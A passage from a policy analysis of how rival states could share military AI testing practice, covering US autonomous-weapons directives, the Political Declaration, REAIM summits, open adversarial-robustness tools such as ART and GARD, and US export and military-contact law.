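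Joint development lets A's engineers watch the tool being built and ask why it works as it does. This helps only if they can also change the tool. Some of Crypto's engineers noticed that its encryption was weak, and one of them, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to read the messages. Managers discovered the algorithm after it had gone into 50 machines. They sold those machines to banks and restored the rigged version for other customers. "Not all questions appeared to be welcome," Caflisch told Miller. Joint development also gives A its closest look at how B's engineers think, so it eases B's fear the least.

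A neutral third party could test the tool for both sides without giving either one the other's secrets. But Swissinfo says Crypto did business under the guise of Swiss neutrality. SecurityWeek reports that a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and that it had benefited from the arrangement. The Swiss government learned of it only in late 2019. A and B might do better if each chose a laboratory and they accepted the tool only if both laboratories approved it. Neither laboratory would have to be neutral, but both could still miss a well-hidden backdoor.

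### Why simple methods are easier to accept

These remedies work best when the recipient can understand everything it receives. For example, A's statisticians can confirm with a pocket calculator that 3,000 error-free trials support a claimed error rate of one in a thousand. They don't have to trust B, and the arithmetic contains nothing B could use against A's ships.

A checklist of sea conditions is nearly as safe, because A's officers know what spray and dusk look like and can add any conditions B left out. A trained filter is the least safe, since A would have to rely on B's honesty or on detection methods that B's experts may know how to defeat. The filter could prevent more accidents than a checklist, particularly in a navy with few AI engineers, but such a navy is also the least able to inspect it.

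An honest B therefore has a reason to offer less than it could. It might give A the written procedure for building a filter and let A train one on A's own pictures. A's filter would probably be worse than B's at first, but if A installs it, it will prevent more accidents than a better filter from B that A's officers leave switched off.

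## Published US policy and the exchange of practice under the Political Declaration

A state can also help its rivals without dealing with them, by publishing its rules and test procedures. The United States has published rules for autonomous weapons since 2012, and in 2023 it invited other governments to endorse the Political Declaration, a list of commitments that drew heavily on its own policy. More than 50 did, but China and Russia did not. The United States has since suspended its work on the declaration.

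### How publication could reach a rival

Suppose B puts its procedure for testing armed drones on a public website. A's engineers download it and compare it with their own. They may copy parts of it to save work, since B may have needed two years to list the conditions that confuse recognition software. They may also copy it because it has become the standard. If the countries that buy A's drones start asking for the kind of test record B requires, A's manufacturers will have to produce one, which A's navy can also get at little extra cost. Political scientists call this kind of spread "norm diffusion".

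When B publishes a procedure, the two states don't have to negotiate, and A doesn't have to admit that it needs help, which was also an advantage of McNaughton's speech on nuclear locks. A also needs little trust in B, since it receives no code. But A's engineers can't question the people who wrote the procedure, and B may never learn whether they used it. B also has to leave out anything it wants to keep from even one possible reader.

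A published procedure prevents an accident only if several people act on it. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that A's engineers read it, a 50 per cent chance that they then find a gap in their own tests, a 30 per cent chance that their superiors pay for more trials, and a 50 per cent chance that commanders respect the results. The chance that the procedure changes how A uses its drones is about 7 per cent. If that change would save B 0.3 units a year, as in the earlier illustration, publication is worth about 0.02 units a year. That justifies publishing a document that costs almost nothing to release, but not one that reveals a weakness in B's drones.

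### The directive on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. As of March 2026, its latest revision was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), includes guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. It requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

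An engineer in A's navy could take several design rules from the directive. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator before going on. Operators must be able to understand the controls and see what state the system is in. Senior officials must approve most weapons that could choose and attack targets by themselves, once before formal development and again before fielding. The first review matters because a navy that discovers a basic design fault after building 200 drones will be reluctant to scrap them.

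The directive also lists causes of failure. Those in the 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, include jamming, decoys, interference in the supply chain and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A tester could go through the list and ask what the drone would do in each case. The new crane on B's patrol boat is an example of the last cause. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" partly by what the human operators meant to attack, so a navy that adopted the definition would have to record the sinking as a failure even if the code had run as written.

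The engineer would not learn from the directive how many trials to run, which scenes to include or what error rate is acceptable. "Appropriate" human judgment also has no fixed meaning. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023), although readers often take it for a ban.

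The directive's scope is also in some doubt. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the system does without an operator, but the CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still apply the definition to the drone or missile and overlook the software that assigns its targets. If A copied the rule and read it that way, it would carefully test the drone that sank B's boat but might not test a program ashore that told the drone where to go. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) also calls for updating the definitions, but not replacing them.

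### Principles, manuals and test software

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Engineers can turn some of these into tasks. Traceability requires developers to record where the data came from and how they built the model. Reliability requires them to define the system's uses and test it within those uses. Governability requires a way to switch off a system that starts behaving in unintended ways. A's developers could follow all of this and still miss spray and dusk, because the principles include no method for finding the conditions in which a model fails.

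The test guidance is more practical. The 2024 manual on operational testing and the 2025 guidebook on developmental testing are for people who plan trials. One method in this field is runtime assurance, in which a simple program that engineers can check thoroughly monitors a complex one and takes over if the complex one is about to break a limit. On A's drone, the simple program might store only the boundary of the patrol area and the route home. It couldn't distinguish a patrol boat from a missile boat, but it could stop the drone from chasing either one across that boundary.

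Some of the Pentagon's test software is public too. Its JATIC programme has funded open-source tools for testing AI models, including one that alters pictures to imitate effects such as blur. A's engineers could use this tool on their own pictures without asking permission.

A more recent example is a Pentagon instruction on AI-assisted programming that took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, programmers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test the software. A navy could adopt these rules with few changes, and they would add little to its combat capability.

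### Has anyone copied them?

As with the Soviet locks, similarity doesn't prove copying, since an engineer who has seen a drone malfunction can think of an off switch independently. Shared wording is better evidence, especially where the writers could easily have chosen other words.

By this test, NATO's October 2021 principles on AI draw a good deal on the Pentagon's. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes NATO's requirement for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase the Pentagon had used in its own principles 20 months earlier. Both texts also call for "explicit, well-defined" uses and for testing across a system's whole life. The United States, as a NATO member, helped to agree the text, so the overlap partly reflects the United States restating its own policy. Britain's wording differs more. The Cove gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and Britain's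 wider doctrine as "meaningful human control", so the British may have worked out their policy separately or preferred their own terms for a shared idea.

Evidence from China and Russia is much weaker. In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN weapons conference. It called for safer and more reliable technology, human control of weapons, and measures that let people suspend them at any time. This resembles the American principle of governability, but the wording is different and the idea is obvious. At UN talks in 2023, more than ten years after the American directive, Russia circulated a concept for its armed forces' use of AI weapons. Governments had been discussing the subject at the UN for years by then, so Russian officials had many other reasons to write one.

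The list of 22 from unofficial talks is still the clearest Chinese agreement to detailed testing practices, which suggests that the talks achieved something publication had not. Better evidence of copying would be a Chinese test standard that listed the directive's causes of failure in the same order, or a Russian manual that cited American guidance. Such documents could exist in secret, as most military test manuals do, so the public record can't show that publication has failed to influence either country.

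Militaries copy rivals when they see an advantage in battle. CSIS reports that Russian military theorists have repeatedly named Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, as a Ukrainian advantage, and that Moscow is urgently building its own equivalent, called Svod. This copying required no agreement with Ukraine, but Russian officers could see what Delta did for the Ukrainians. The benefit of good testing is harder to see because it consists of accidents that don't happen. American publications might persuade more foreign officers if they included cases in which testing kept a weapon from failing in combat, although those cases would also be the most useful to an enemy.

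### What the Political Declaration commits states to

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and released a revised text that November. The Declaration contains ten measures, none legally binding. Several closely follow the Pentagon's 2020 principles, so a government that endorsed them in effect accepted American wording.

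Under the Political Declaration, endorsing states should give each military AI system explicit, well-defined uses and test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning in service, they should check that its critical safety features haven't got worse. They should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Other measures cover legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, and training that makes operators less prone to automation bias.

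A navy that took these measures seriously would have had to decide whether the drone was meant to operate at dusk in heavy spray and, if so, test it in those conditions. These steps could have saved B's patrol boat. But the Declaration sets no error rates and provides for no inspections. Under one measure, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit its methods and data sources, but foreign officials have no right to see them. B could not tell from A's signature whether A had tested anything.

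Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reported 47 endorsing states in late 2023. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wrote in Breaking Defense that the total later passed 50. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) lists Britain, Japan, Australia, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic among the endorsers. The number of endorsers is a poor measure of what the Declaration achieved, because a country with no armed drones gives up nothing by promising to test them. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed it, and they matter more for accidents between major powers than most of the endorsers combined.

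### The meeting of March 2024

The endorsing states first met on 19 and 20 March 2024. They divided the work among three groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight, and the United States and Bahrain led the assurance group. That group was potentially the most useful part of the project for anyone interested in test methods, because officials could ask each other questions they couldn't resolve by reading a published document.

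The day before the meeting, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) suggested in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that endorsing states share results from evaluations and red teams. The states could begin with joint exercises and, if they came to trust each other, move on to exchanging questionnaires about their datasets and the prompts their red teams had used.

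Shoker and colleagues also thought such disclosures could help in a crisis, because a state's claim that a weakness caused an incident may be more believable if the state had already disclosed that weakness. If A had warned a year earlier that its software sometimes misread small vessels in spray, B would have had some reason to believe A's account of the sinking. But the warning would have been risky for A, because B could have used it to hide its missile boats.

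Public accounts of what the states exchanged are much vaguer. A notice for a later side event, UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, mentions expert-level exchanges, sharing of best practices and capacity-building, but no test method that one country took from another. Officials may have exchanged useful material in private, but there is no public example comparable to the American-Russian work on warhead safety.

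Even allies had cooperated little on testing. CSET found in 2021 that it was an important but under-represented part of military AI cooperation between the United States and its partners. Exchanging red-team results among some 50 countries was therefore an ambitious step, and it would still have left out the rivals. For China or Russia to learn what the group had learned, the group would have had to publish it or share it through a separate channel.

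### Three summits and a shrinking list of signatures

The Netherlands started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which include companies and researchers as well as governments. The organizers didn't invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, so the summits could directly reach only one of the two main rivals, China.

| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China | Russia |
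|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states | Yes | No | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No | Not invited |
| A Coruña text, 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | No | No | Not invited |

In 2023 China joined the short, general call to action at The Hague, but it later declined the more detailed blueprint in Seoul. A Reuters report of February 2026, carried by The Straits Times as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, wrongly places China outside the Hague text as well as the Seoul one.

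The A Coruña text contains 20 principles, including robust testing and the exchange of information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Attendees also said that tension between the United States and Europe made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a commentator who said China objected partly because terms such as "responsible use" were vague.

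The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear binding themselves if their adversaries don't do the same. That dilemma explains reluctance to restrict weapons better than reluctance to test them. A state benefits from finding its drones' errors before a war even if its enemy does no testing, as long as the trials don't take too long.

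The summits will continue, with a fourth planned for Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). China and Russia attended informal talks on military AI among UN members in Geneva in June 2026, but the United States did not. Russia called the REAIM process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on others. This is awkward for a strategy that depends on rivals adopting American standards, because Russia sees those standards as other countries' project and the United States was absent from talks where it could have explained them to Russian and Chinese officials.

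### How things stand in late 2026

The directive still appears to be in force in its 2023 form, but a new version is overdue. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but there was no public sign of a reissued directive by early October. US law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, so a change would be hard to keep secret for long.

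By July 2026 the United States had suspended its efforts on the Political Declaration, Just Security reports, despite considerable support among like-minded states. The text remains available, and the other endorsing states can still meet. But the Declaration was an American project, and no other government is known to have taken it over.

The June memorandum gives mixed signals about testing. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and it orders officials to prepare standardized test methods within 120 days. Officials are to publish these "where appropriate", so the American document most useful to a foreign tester may come out later or may be secret. The memorandum also says that earlier governments slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". It replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance, which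 included a public list of minimum safeguards, so a rival that had copied the list would be using one that the United States has withdrawn.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and states that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The only public version dates from 2018. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's statement and the new text could both be accurate, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future, but a Chinese officer would have good reason to wonder which one to plan for.

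In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational tests to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its earlier size. He said a review had found redundant work there. The office had issued the 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems less than six months before. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut doesn't prove that American weapons now get less testing, but it leaves fewer independent officials to notice if testing declines.

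Several orders from late September 2026 put more weight on speed. Hegseth's memorandum creating Project Agincourt, a plan for a new autonomous warfare command, calls for a new way of buying weapons that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Another memorandum, on defences against drones, says legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. It also forbids a military service to repeat a safety review unless a material change has created a new risk, ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. This may be reasonable, because repeating an identical review wastes time, and a base under drone attack is in danger while it waits. The order applies only to counter-drone systems, but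 it instructs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and a Russian reader might apply the same reasoning to all weapons.

The Washington Post reported on 26 September that American and Russian negotiators had removed safeguards from a draft UN agreement on AI weapons. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) notes that the Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had reviewed. A government can reasonably keep a rule at home and refuse to put it in an international text, but refusing makes it harder to present the rule as a standard for everyone.

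### Whether a published rule proves anything

The usual objection is that publishing a policy is easy and therefore proves little. Suppose state A thinks the military of its rival B is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 90 per cent of careful militaries and 80 per cent of careless ones would publish a directive like the Pentagon's. Reading B's directive should raise A's estimate that B is careful from 50 to about 53 per cent. Evidence that is harder to fake would change A's estimate much more. If 40 per cent of careful militaries but only 5 per cent of careless ones would publicly delay a weapon because it had failed a test, one such delay would raise A's estimate from 50 to 89 per cent.

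Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change" and said that one aim was to give people inside and outside the Pentagon a common understanding of the directive. This answers part of the objection, though it doesn't show that the reviews are any good. A reader who knows that the directive permits autonomous weapons after a review won't mistake the next such weapon for a broken promise.

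Shoker and colleagues give a stronger reply, because they judge a measure partly by whether a state keeps to it when relations are bad. They point out that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine. By the same reasoning, a directive that has lasted through three presidents and a change of party is better evidence than a new one. That reasoning now also counts against the United States, which has dropped the Declaration and withdrawn the Biden safeguards while competition with China is intense.

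Publication also lets outsiders check US policy. CSIS and Tan could argue about what counts as an autonomous weapon because the definition was public. Foreign governments will be able to compare the next version with the last and see, for example, whether the Pentagon has removed the requirement for senior review. The targeting doctrine was unpublished, so they had to wait for a journalist to obtain a copy.

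The objection is weakest against material that teaches something. A's tester can use the list of failure causes whether or not the Pentagon follows it. B needs credibility to convince A that B's own drones are under control, but not to persuade A to test at dusk. For that, B could publish the test conditions, the reasons for including them and a worked example on a civilian model. The American directive contains none of these, and the manuals contain only some of them.

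## Open civilian research that rival militaries already use

Civilian researchers have published much of what a navy needs to start testing recognition software. State B can't withhold this knowledge from state A, so it can only decide whether to share its unpublished knowledge.

### How the knowledge spreads

Computer scientists usually post their papers online for free. Many also release a library, a collection of ready-made programs, so that others can use a method without rewriting it. Public benchmarks let anyone run the same tests and compare results. *RobustBench* (2020), for example, measures how well image-recognition models withstand deliberate tampering. US Army and Navy research offices supported some of its authors. Some developers also release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so testers can examine and attack the model for as long as they like.

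Researchers can learn from each other what papers leave out, for example by asking at a conference which experiments failed. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American safety research has no foreign co-author.

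### From a discovery to a Pentagon toolkit

By 2014 Christian Szegedy of Google and his colleagues had found that changes too small for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel a picture. To find such a change, a tester works out how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would affect the model's score for the correct label, then shifts every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, keeping the change within a set limit. Repeating this over many pictures at different limits gives an error rate for each limit. A model that labels 95 of 100 unaltered pictures correctly might get only 40 right after changes that nobody would notice.

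*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a library in which IBM researchers collected many such attacks. The toolbox, known as ART, works with the most popular machine-learning software, and its licence lets anyone, including a foreign navy, use and change the code. IBM moved it to a branch of the Linux Foundation in 2020. The foundation lists 39 attack and 29 defence modules in ART.

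The US military then paid to improve it. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) illustrated the danger with an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. According to DARPA's *GARD*, most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks, and the programme looked for broader ones.

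DARPA (2021) announced that GARD's researchers had made their test tools public. Armory uses ART to test a defence against known attacks under repeatable conditions. A dataset supports the study of printed patches that fool object detectors when stuck on real objects. Google contributed a set of defences already known to be broken, so that people could practise finding the faults. Of these tools, Google's comes closest to giving people practical experience, which papers rarely do.

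The tools soon returned to the military. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, pointed readers to the public versions in *GARD* (2022). *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), lists ART and Armory among the tools for its own testers. In March 2024 a DARPA official said CDAO had received some of GARD's tools and could adapt them to military needs, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). GARD was then winding down, after a final budget request of $10 million.

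IBM has since made a version of ART for Pentagon testers. *Introduction to HEART* describes it as a curated subset tailored to defence uses. Anyone can install it with a single command, according to IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)*. The Pentagon also kept funding open tools after GARD. In November 2024 the software company Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to extend two open-source toolkits, one for explaining a model's outputs and one for testing how a model handles natural changes in an image.

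### What Chinese military researchers read

Researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have studied the same literature. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reviews 69 papers on attacks that work on real objects. Most of its authors were at China's Academy of Military Science or the National University of Defense Technology. They found the papers through Google Scholar, the proceedings of eight international conferences and the papers' own references. They argue that building robust systems requires studying attacks thoroughly, but also say their review can help people develop stronger attacks.

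*A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (2022), by Li, Sun and two colleagues at the same university, covers ways to measure how well a model resists tampering. It appeared in an open Chinese journal.

These two reviews are good evidence that Chinese military academics know the open research on robustness, but they don't show that any PLA unit tests its drones this way. There is no public record of who downloads ART, and a navy that used it would have no reason to announce it.

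### What the PLA buys

There is more evidence that rival militaries use open models than that they use open test methods. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Academy of Military Science had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, into a military chatbot. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop people who already had the weights.

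In June 2025 the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defence industry were using Chinese models alongside ones from Meta, OpenAI and the international research project BigScience. Part of its evidence came from patent applications, including some for methods of processing satellite images and writing intelligence products, but applicants may never build the designs they describe.

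Later procurement records mostly name Chinese models. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, The Jerusalem Post reports.

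The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months. If Jamestown found 50 that mention DeepSeek, that would be one in 90,000. This ratio is a poor measure of how widely the PLA uses DeepSeek, because most notices have nothing to do with AI and secret contracts don't appear on the site. CSET counted 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 of AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organizations, or about four notices a day. Bidders may also mention DeepSeek to impress buyers.

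The worry about Llama is therefore out of date. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories now publish their own weights and that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. If American companies stopped releasing weights tomorrow, the PLA would still have strong models to adapt. These notices are evidence that open capability spreads, but they do not show whether anyone tests the resulting systems properly. Only the reviews of robustness research bear directly on safety knowledge.

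### Research that flows the other way

American military testers use Chinese work too. IBM's *DoD Tutorial* follows Amelia, a fictional Pentagon engineer, as she tests a drone's object detector. Her images come from VisDrone, a dataset that a team at Tianjin University compiled. Her detector uses ResNet, a network design that Microsoft's research lab in Beijing introduced in 2015.

Chinese groups also publish work on robustness. *RobustART* (2021), led from Beihang University in Beijing, compared how 49 standard network designs and about 1,200 computer-generated ones performed under deliberate tampering and natural disturbances. The project released more than 100 trained models for others to test. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on detecting tampered training data in military object recognition, cites two defences by Chinese researchers, one against patches and one against backdoors, though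 a citation alone doesn't show that a defence is in use. Wallin and Reddie think American companies and government developers could learn from Chinese scholars' work on assurance.

### What is left for B to share

Because ART is already public, B could give A a copy without revealing anything, but the copy wouldn't help A either. Deliberate help is useful or risky only when B shares what its testers have learned and recorded for themselves.

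| Already public | What B could add | New risk to B |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries of attacks | Which attacks have fooled drones at sea | A tries them on B's drones |
| Photographs of streets and cars | Pictures of warships in spray and at dusk | A trains on them and learns what B's cameras can see |
| Written advice on testing | An experienced tester's help with odd results | The tester reveals B's priorities |
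| Companies' accounts of their failures | Records of B's own failed patrols | A learns when to attack |

Even a selection from public material can be sensitive. If B singles out three of ART's 39 attack modules as worth worrying about, A may learn which ones work on B's drones.

Amelia's tutorial shows why experience matters. The code in its first exercise uses her detector's own labels as the correct answers, so the detector would get a perfect score even if it labeled every truck a bus. The tutorial nevertheless presents a perfect score on five pictures as confirmation that the detector performs well. This is harmless in a lesson on which commands to type, but A's engineers could copy the code and conclude that their drone recognizes ships perfectly, whereas an experienced tester would distrust a perfect score.

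The Pentagon has had the same trouble with its own staff. More than five years after ART appeared, the CDAO presentation still named testers' lack of expertise and a lack of tools for realistic operating conditions as key problems. It warned testers that the measures they started with would be the wrong ones, and that they would almost certainly make mistakes the first time they split their images between training and testing, so they should keep some images in reserve.

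A navy also learns little about battle from published attacks. Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER* (2025), a repost about a DARPA programme on battlefield AI security, notes that researchers usually test attacks in settings far more controlled than a battlefield. Chinese experts whose writings CSET analysed worried about the PLA's military data, its sensors, and its weak standards and practices for testing. Chinese researchers can read open papers as easily as anyone, but those papers have not solved these problems.

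B should therefore credit its help only with the improvement that public tools would not have produced. Suppose A has four accidents per hundred patrols, could cut that to three with public tools, and would cut it to two with B's help as well. B's help then prevents one accident per hundred patrols, not two. If A has the tools but doesn't know how to use them, B's help could prevent both accidents, and a visit from an experienced tester would help more than any software.

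### Should the research stay open?

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, made the best-known argument for openness. He compared the field with cryptography, where designs such as the American encryption standard improve because outsiders try to break them. Secrecy is risky in AI robustness research because, as DARPA noted, defences that researchers believe work against many attacks often fail against slight variations. If only B's engineers examine a defence, B may not discover its flaws until a war. Openness also lets B use the work of foreign researchers, including Chinese ones, and makes A's drones less likely to sink B's boats by mistake.

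Cryptography is an imperfect comparison. A cipher can be public because its users keep a separate key secret and can change it after a leak. B can get some of the same protection by keeping its drone's weights and training pictures secret, but an attack developed on a public model sometimes works on a secret one too. B also can't replace a recognition model across its fleet as quickly as it can change a key.

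People who want to close some of this research also have evidence of how a rival might use it. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks among the ways to defeat an enemy's AI, according to Defense One (2025). PLA analysts have urged planners to study how enemy algorithms make decisions and to manoeuvre in ways that confuse them. A single attack method that works forces the defender to retrain, retest and update every drone. Survey papers also help attackers by collecting years of scattered results in one place.

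How much publication harms B depends on whether A would have found the weakness anyway. Suppose that after a new attack is published, A needs one month to paint its ships and B needs nine months to fix its drones, so B is exposed for eight months. If nobody publishes the attack, A may still discover it in secret, and B might then remain exposed for four years without knowing. Publication shortens B's expected exposure if the chance that A would discover the attack in secret is above about one in six. This assumes that B wouldn't find the weakness itself. If it probably would, the case for publishing is weaker.

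Software security researchers often tell a product's owner about a flaw privately and publish once there is a fix. B could ask its universities and companies to do the same with attacks that work on its drones. The Pentagon already restricts access to some of its test tools. In 2024, testers needed an email address from the US government or certain affiliated research centres to reach its code site, though parts of the toolkit were public.

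The case for secrecy is good for attacks on particular military sensors and test results from drones in service, because A may not have this information and could use it at once. It is much weaker for research on general test methods. US export rules mostly exempt published research, A already has the existing libraries, and Chinese groups would continue to publish. If B closed this research, it would lose outside criticism of its own defences, while A would lose only future papers from B's researchers.

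## What US and Chinese law allows to be shared

American law makes it easier to publish a military test report than to give it to China alone. Suppose a US Navy laboratory has tested the recognition software on a patrol drone and described the trials in a 40-page report. Ten pages explain the method, including the sea conditions, the number of trials and how the testers timed the operators. The other thirty contain error rates for each condition, sample pictures and notes on what fools the software. The Navy wants China's navy to learn from the report and has four ways to pass it on.

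| Route | Main legal obstacle | Who could permit it | What would probably get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish it | Secrecy review | The Pentagon | The ten pages on method |
| Discuss it with Chinese officers | A 1999 law on military contacts | The Secretary of Defense | Points from those ten pages |
| Hand it over with the test data | Arms export rules and the Tiananmen sanctions | The president and the State Department | Almost nothing |
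| Add software and training | The same, plus controls on helping foreign forces | The same | Nothing |

### Secrecy review and publication

The Navy first has to establish whether the report is classified, whichever route it prefers. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information about weapons, and about the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, if its release could be expected to cause damage. The thirty pages would almost certainly qualify. An interdepartmental committee can approve exceptions to the policy on giving classified military information to foreign governments, but an exception for China seems very unlikely. The order also forbids officials to classify a report merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, so the Navy couldn't classify a record of a failed patrol for those reasons alone.

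The ten pages may still be "controlled unclassified information", which is unclassified information that officials must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. Military technical documents of this kind carry a statement of who may receive them, and the responsible office would have to change that statement to allow public release.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules for civilian and dual-use goods, no longer apply to unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it further, according to the August 2026 text in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Releasing it on an open website, in a public library or at a conference that any interested person can attend counts as publication. So does sending a draft to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers, if the writer intends to publish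 it. A closed seminar for Chinese officers would not count.

The EAR also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. A university's study of a ferry detector would qualify, but the Navy's report would not, because the Navy restricted it from the start.

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and their "technical data", which includes the information required to design, build, operate, test or repair them. Information in the public domain is exempt, but the State Department holds that a contractor can't make military data exempt by posting it online. The responsible government department has to approve the release first.

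### Talking to Chinese officers

Section 1201 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2000 limits contacts between the US and Chinese militaries. Congress amended it in 2009 and 2011, and govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, printed in August 2025, gives the current wording. The Secretary of Defense may not authorize a contact between the armed forces and the PLA if it would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 areas, including surveillance, warfighting experiments, transfers of military technology, restricted information, access to Pentagon laboratories and "other advanced capabilities of the Armed Forces".

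A drone's recognition software belongs in at least the last of these areas, but section 1201 bans only exposure that is inappropriate, a word Congress did not define, and that creates a risk. A Secretary could reasonably decide that ten pages already cleared for publication create no risk and let an officer explain them without asking Congress, though a more cautious Secretary could refuse under the same wording.

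The Pentagon has used this flexibility. American and Chinese defence officials held policy talks in Washington in January 2000, less than four months after the law passed, according to the Department of Defense's *Military-to-Military Exchanges with the People's Liberation Army*. In 2015 the US Air Force issued guidance meant to both encourage and limit contacts with Chinese personnel. The guidance rested partly on classified directives (Aftergood 2015, *Regulating US Air Force Contacts with China*), so neither the public nor a Chinese visitor could tell exactly where the limits lay.

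Congress imposed the restriction in response to the broad access Chinese officers had been given to American warships, exercises and even manuals, and to revelations of Chinese nuclear espionage, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China*. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2013) reports that the PLA lists the law among the "obstacles" to better relations. Zhou (2015), an honorary fellow of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, wrote that the law had done more lasting harm to the military relationship than anything else. The PLA would gain from wider access whether or not it improved safety, so its complaints are weak evidence that the law blocks useful talks. A more serious problem is that an American officer who doesn't know what counts as inappropriate will probably say less than the law permits.

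Section 1201 has one exception, for search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations and exercises. Under it, the two navies could hold a joint exercise in which drones search for life rafts at dusk in heavy spray. Their crews would encounter several of the conditions that confuse recognition software without discussing warships. The arms export rules would still apply to any advice on the drones themselves.

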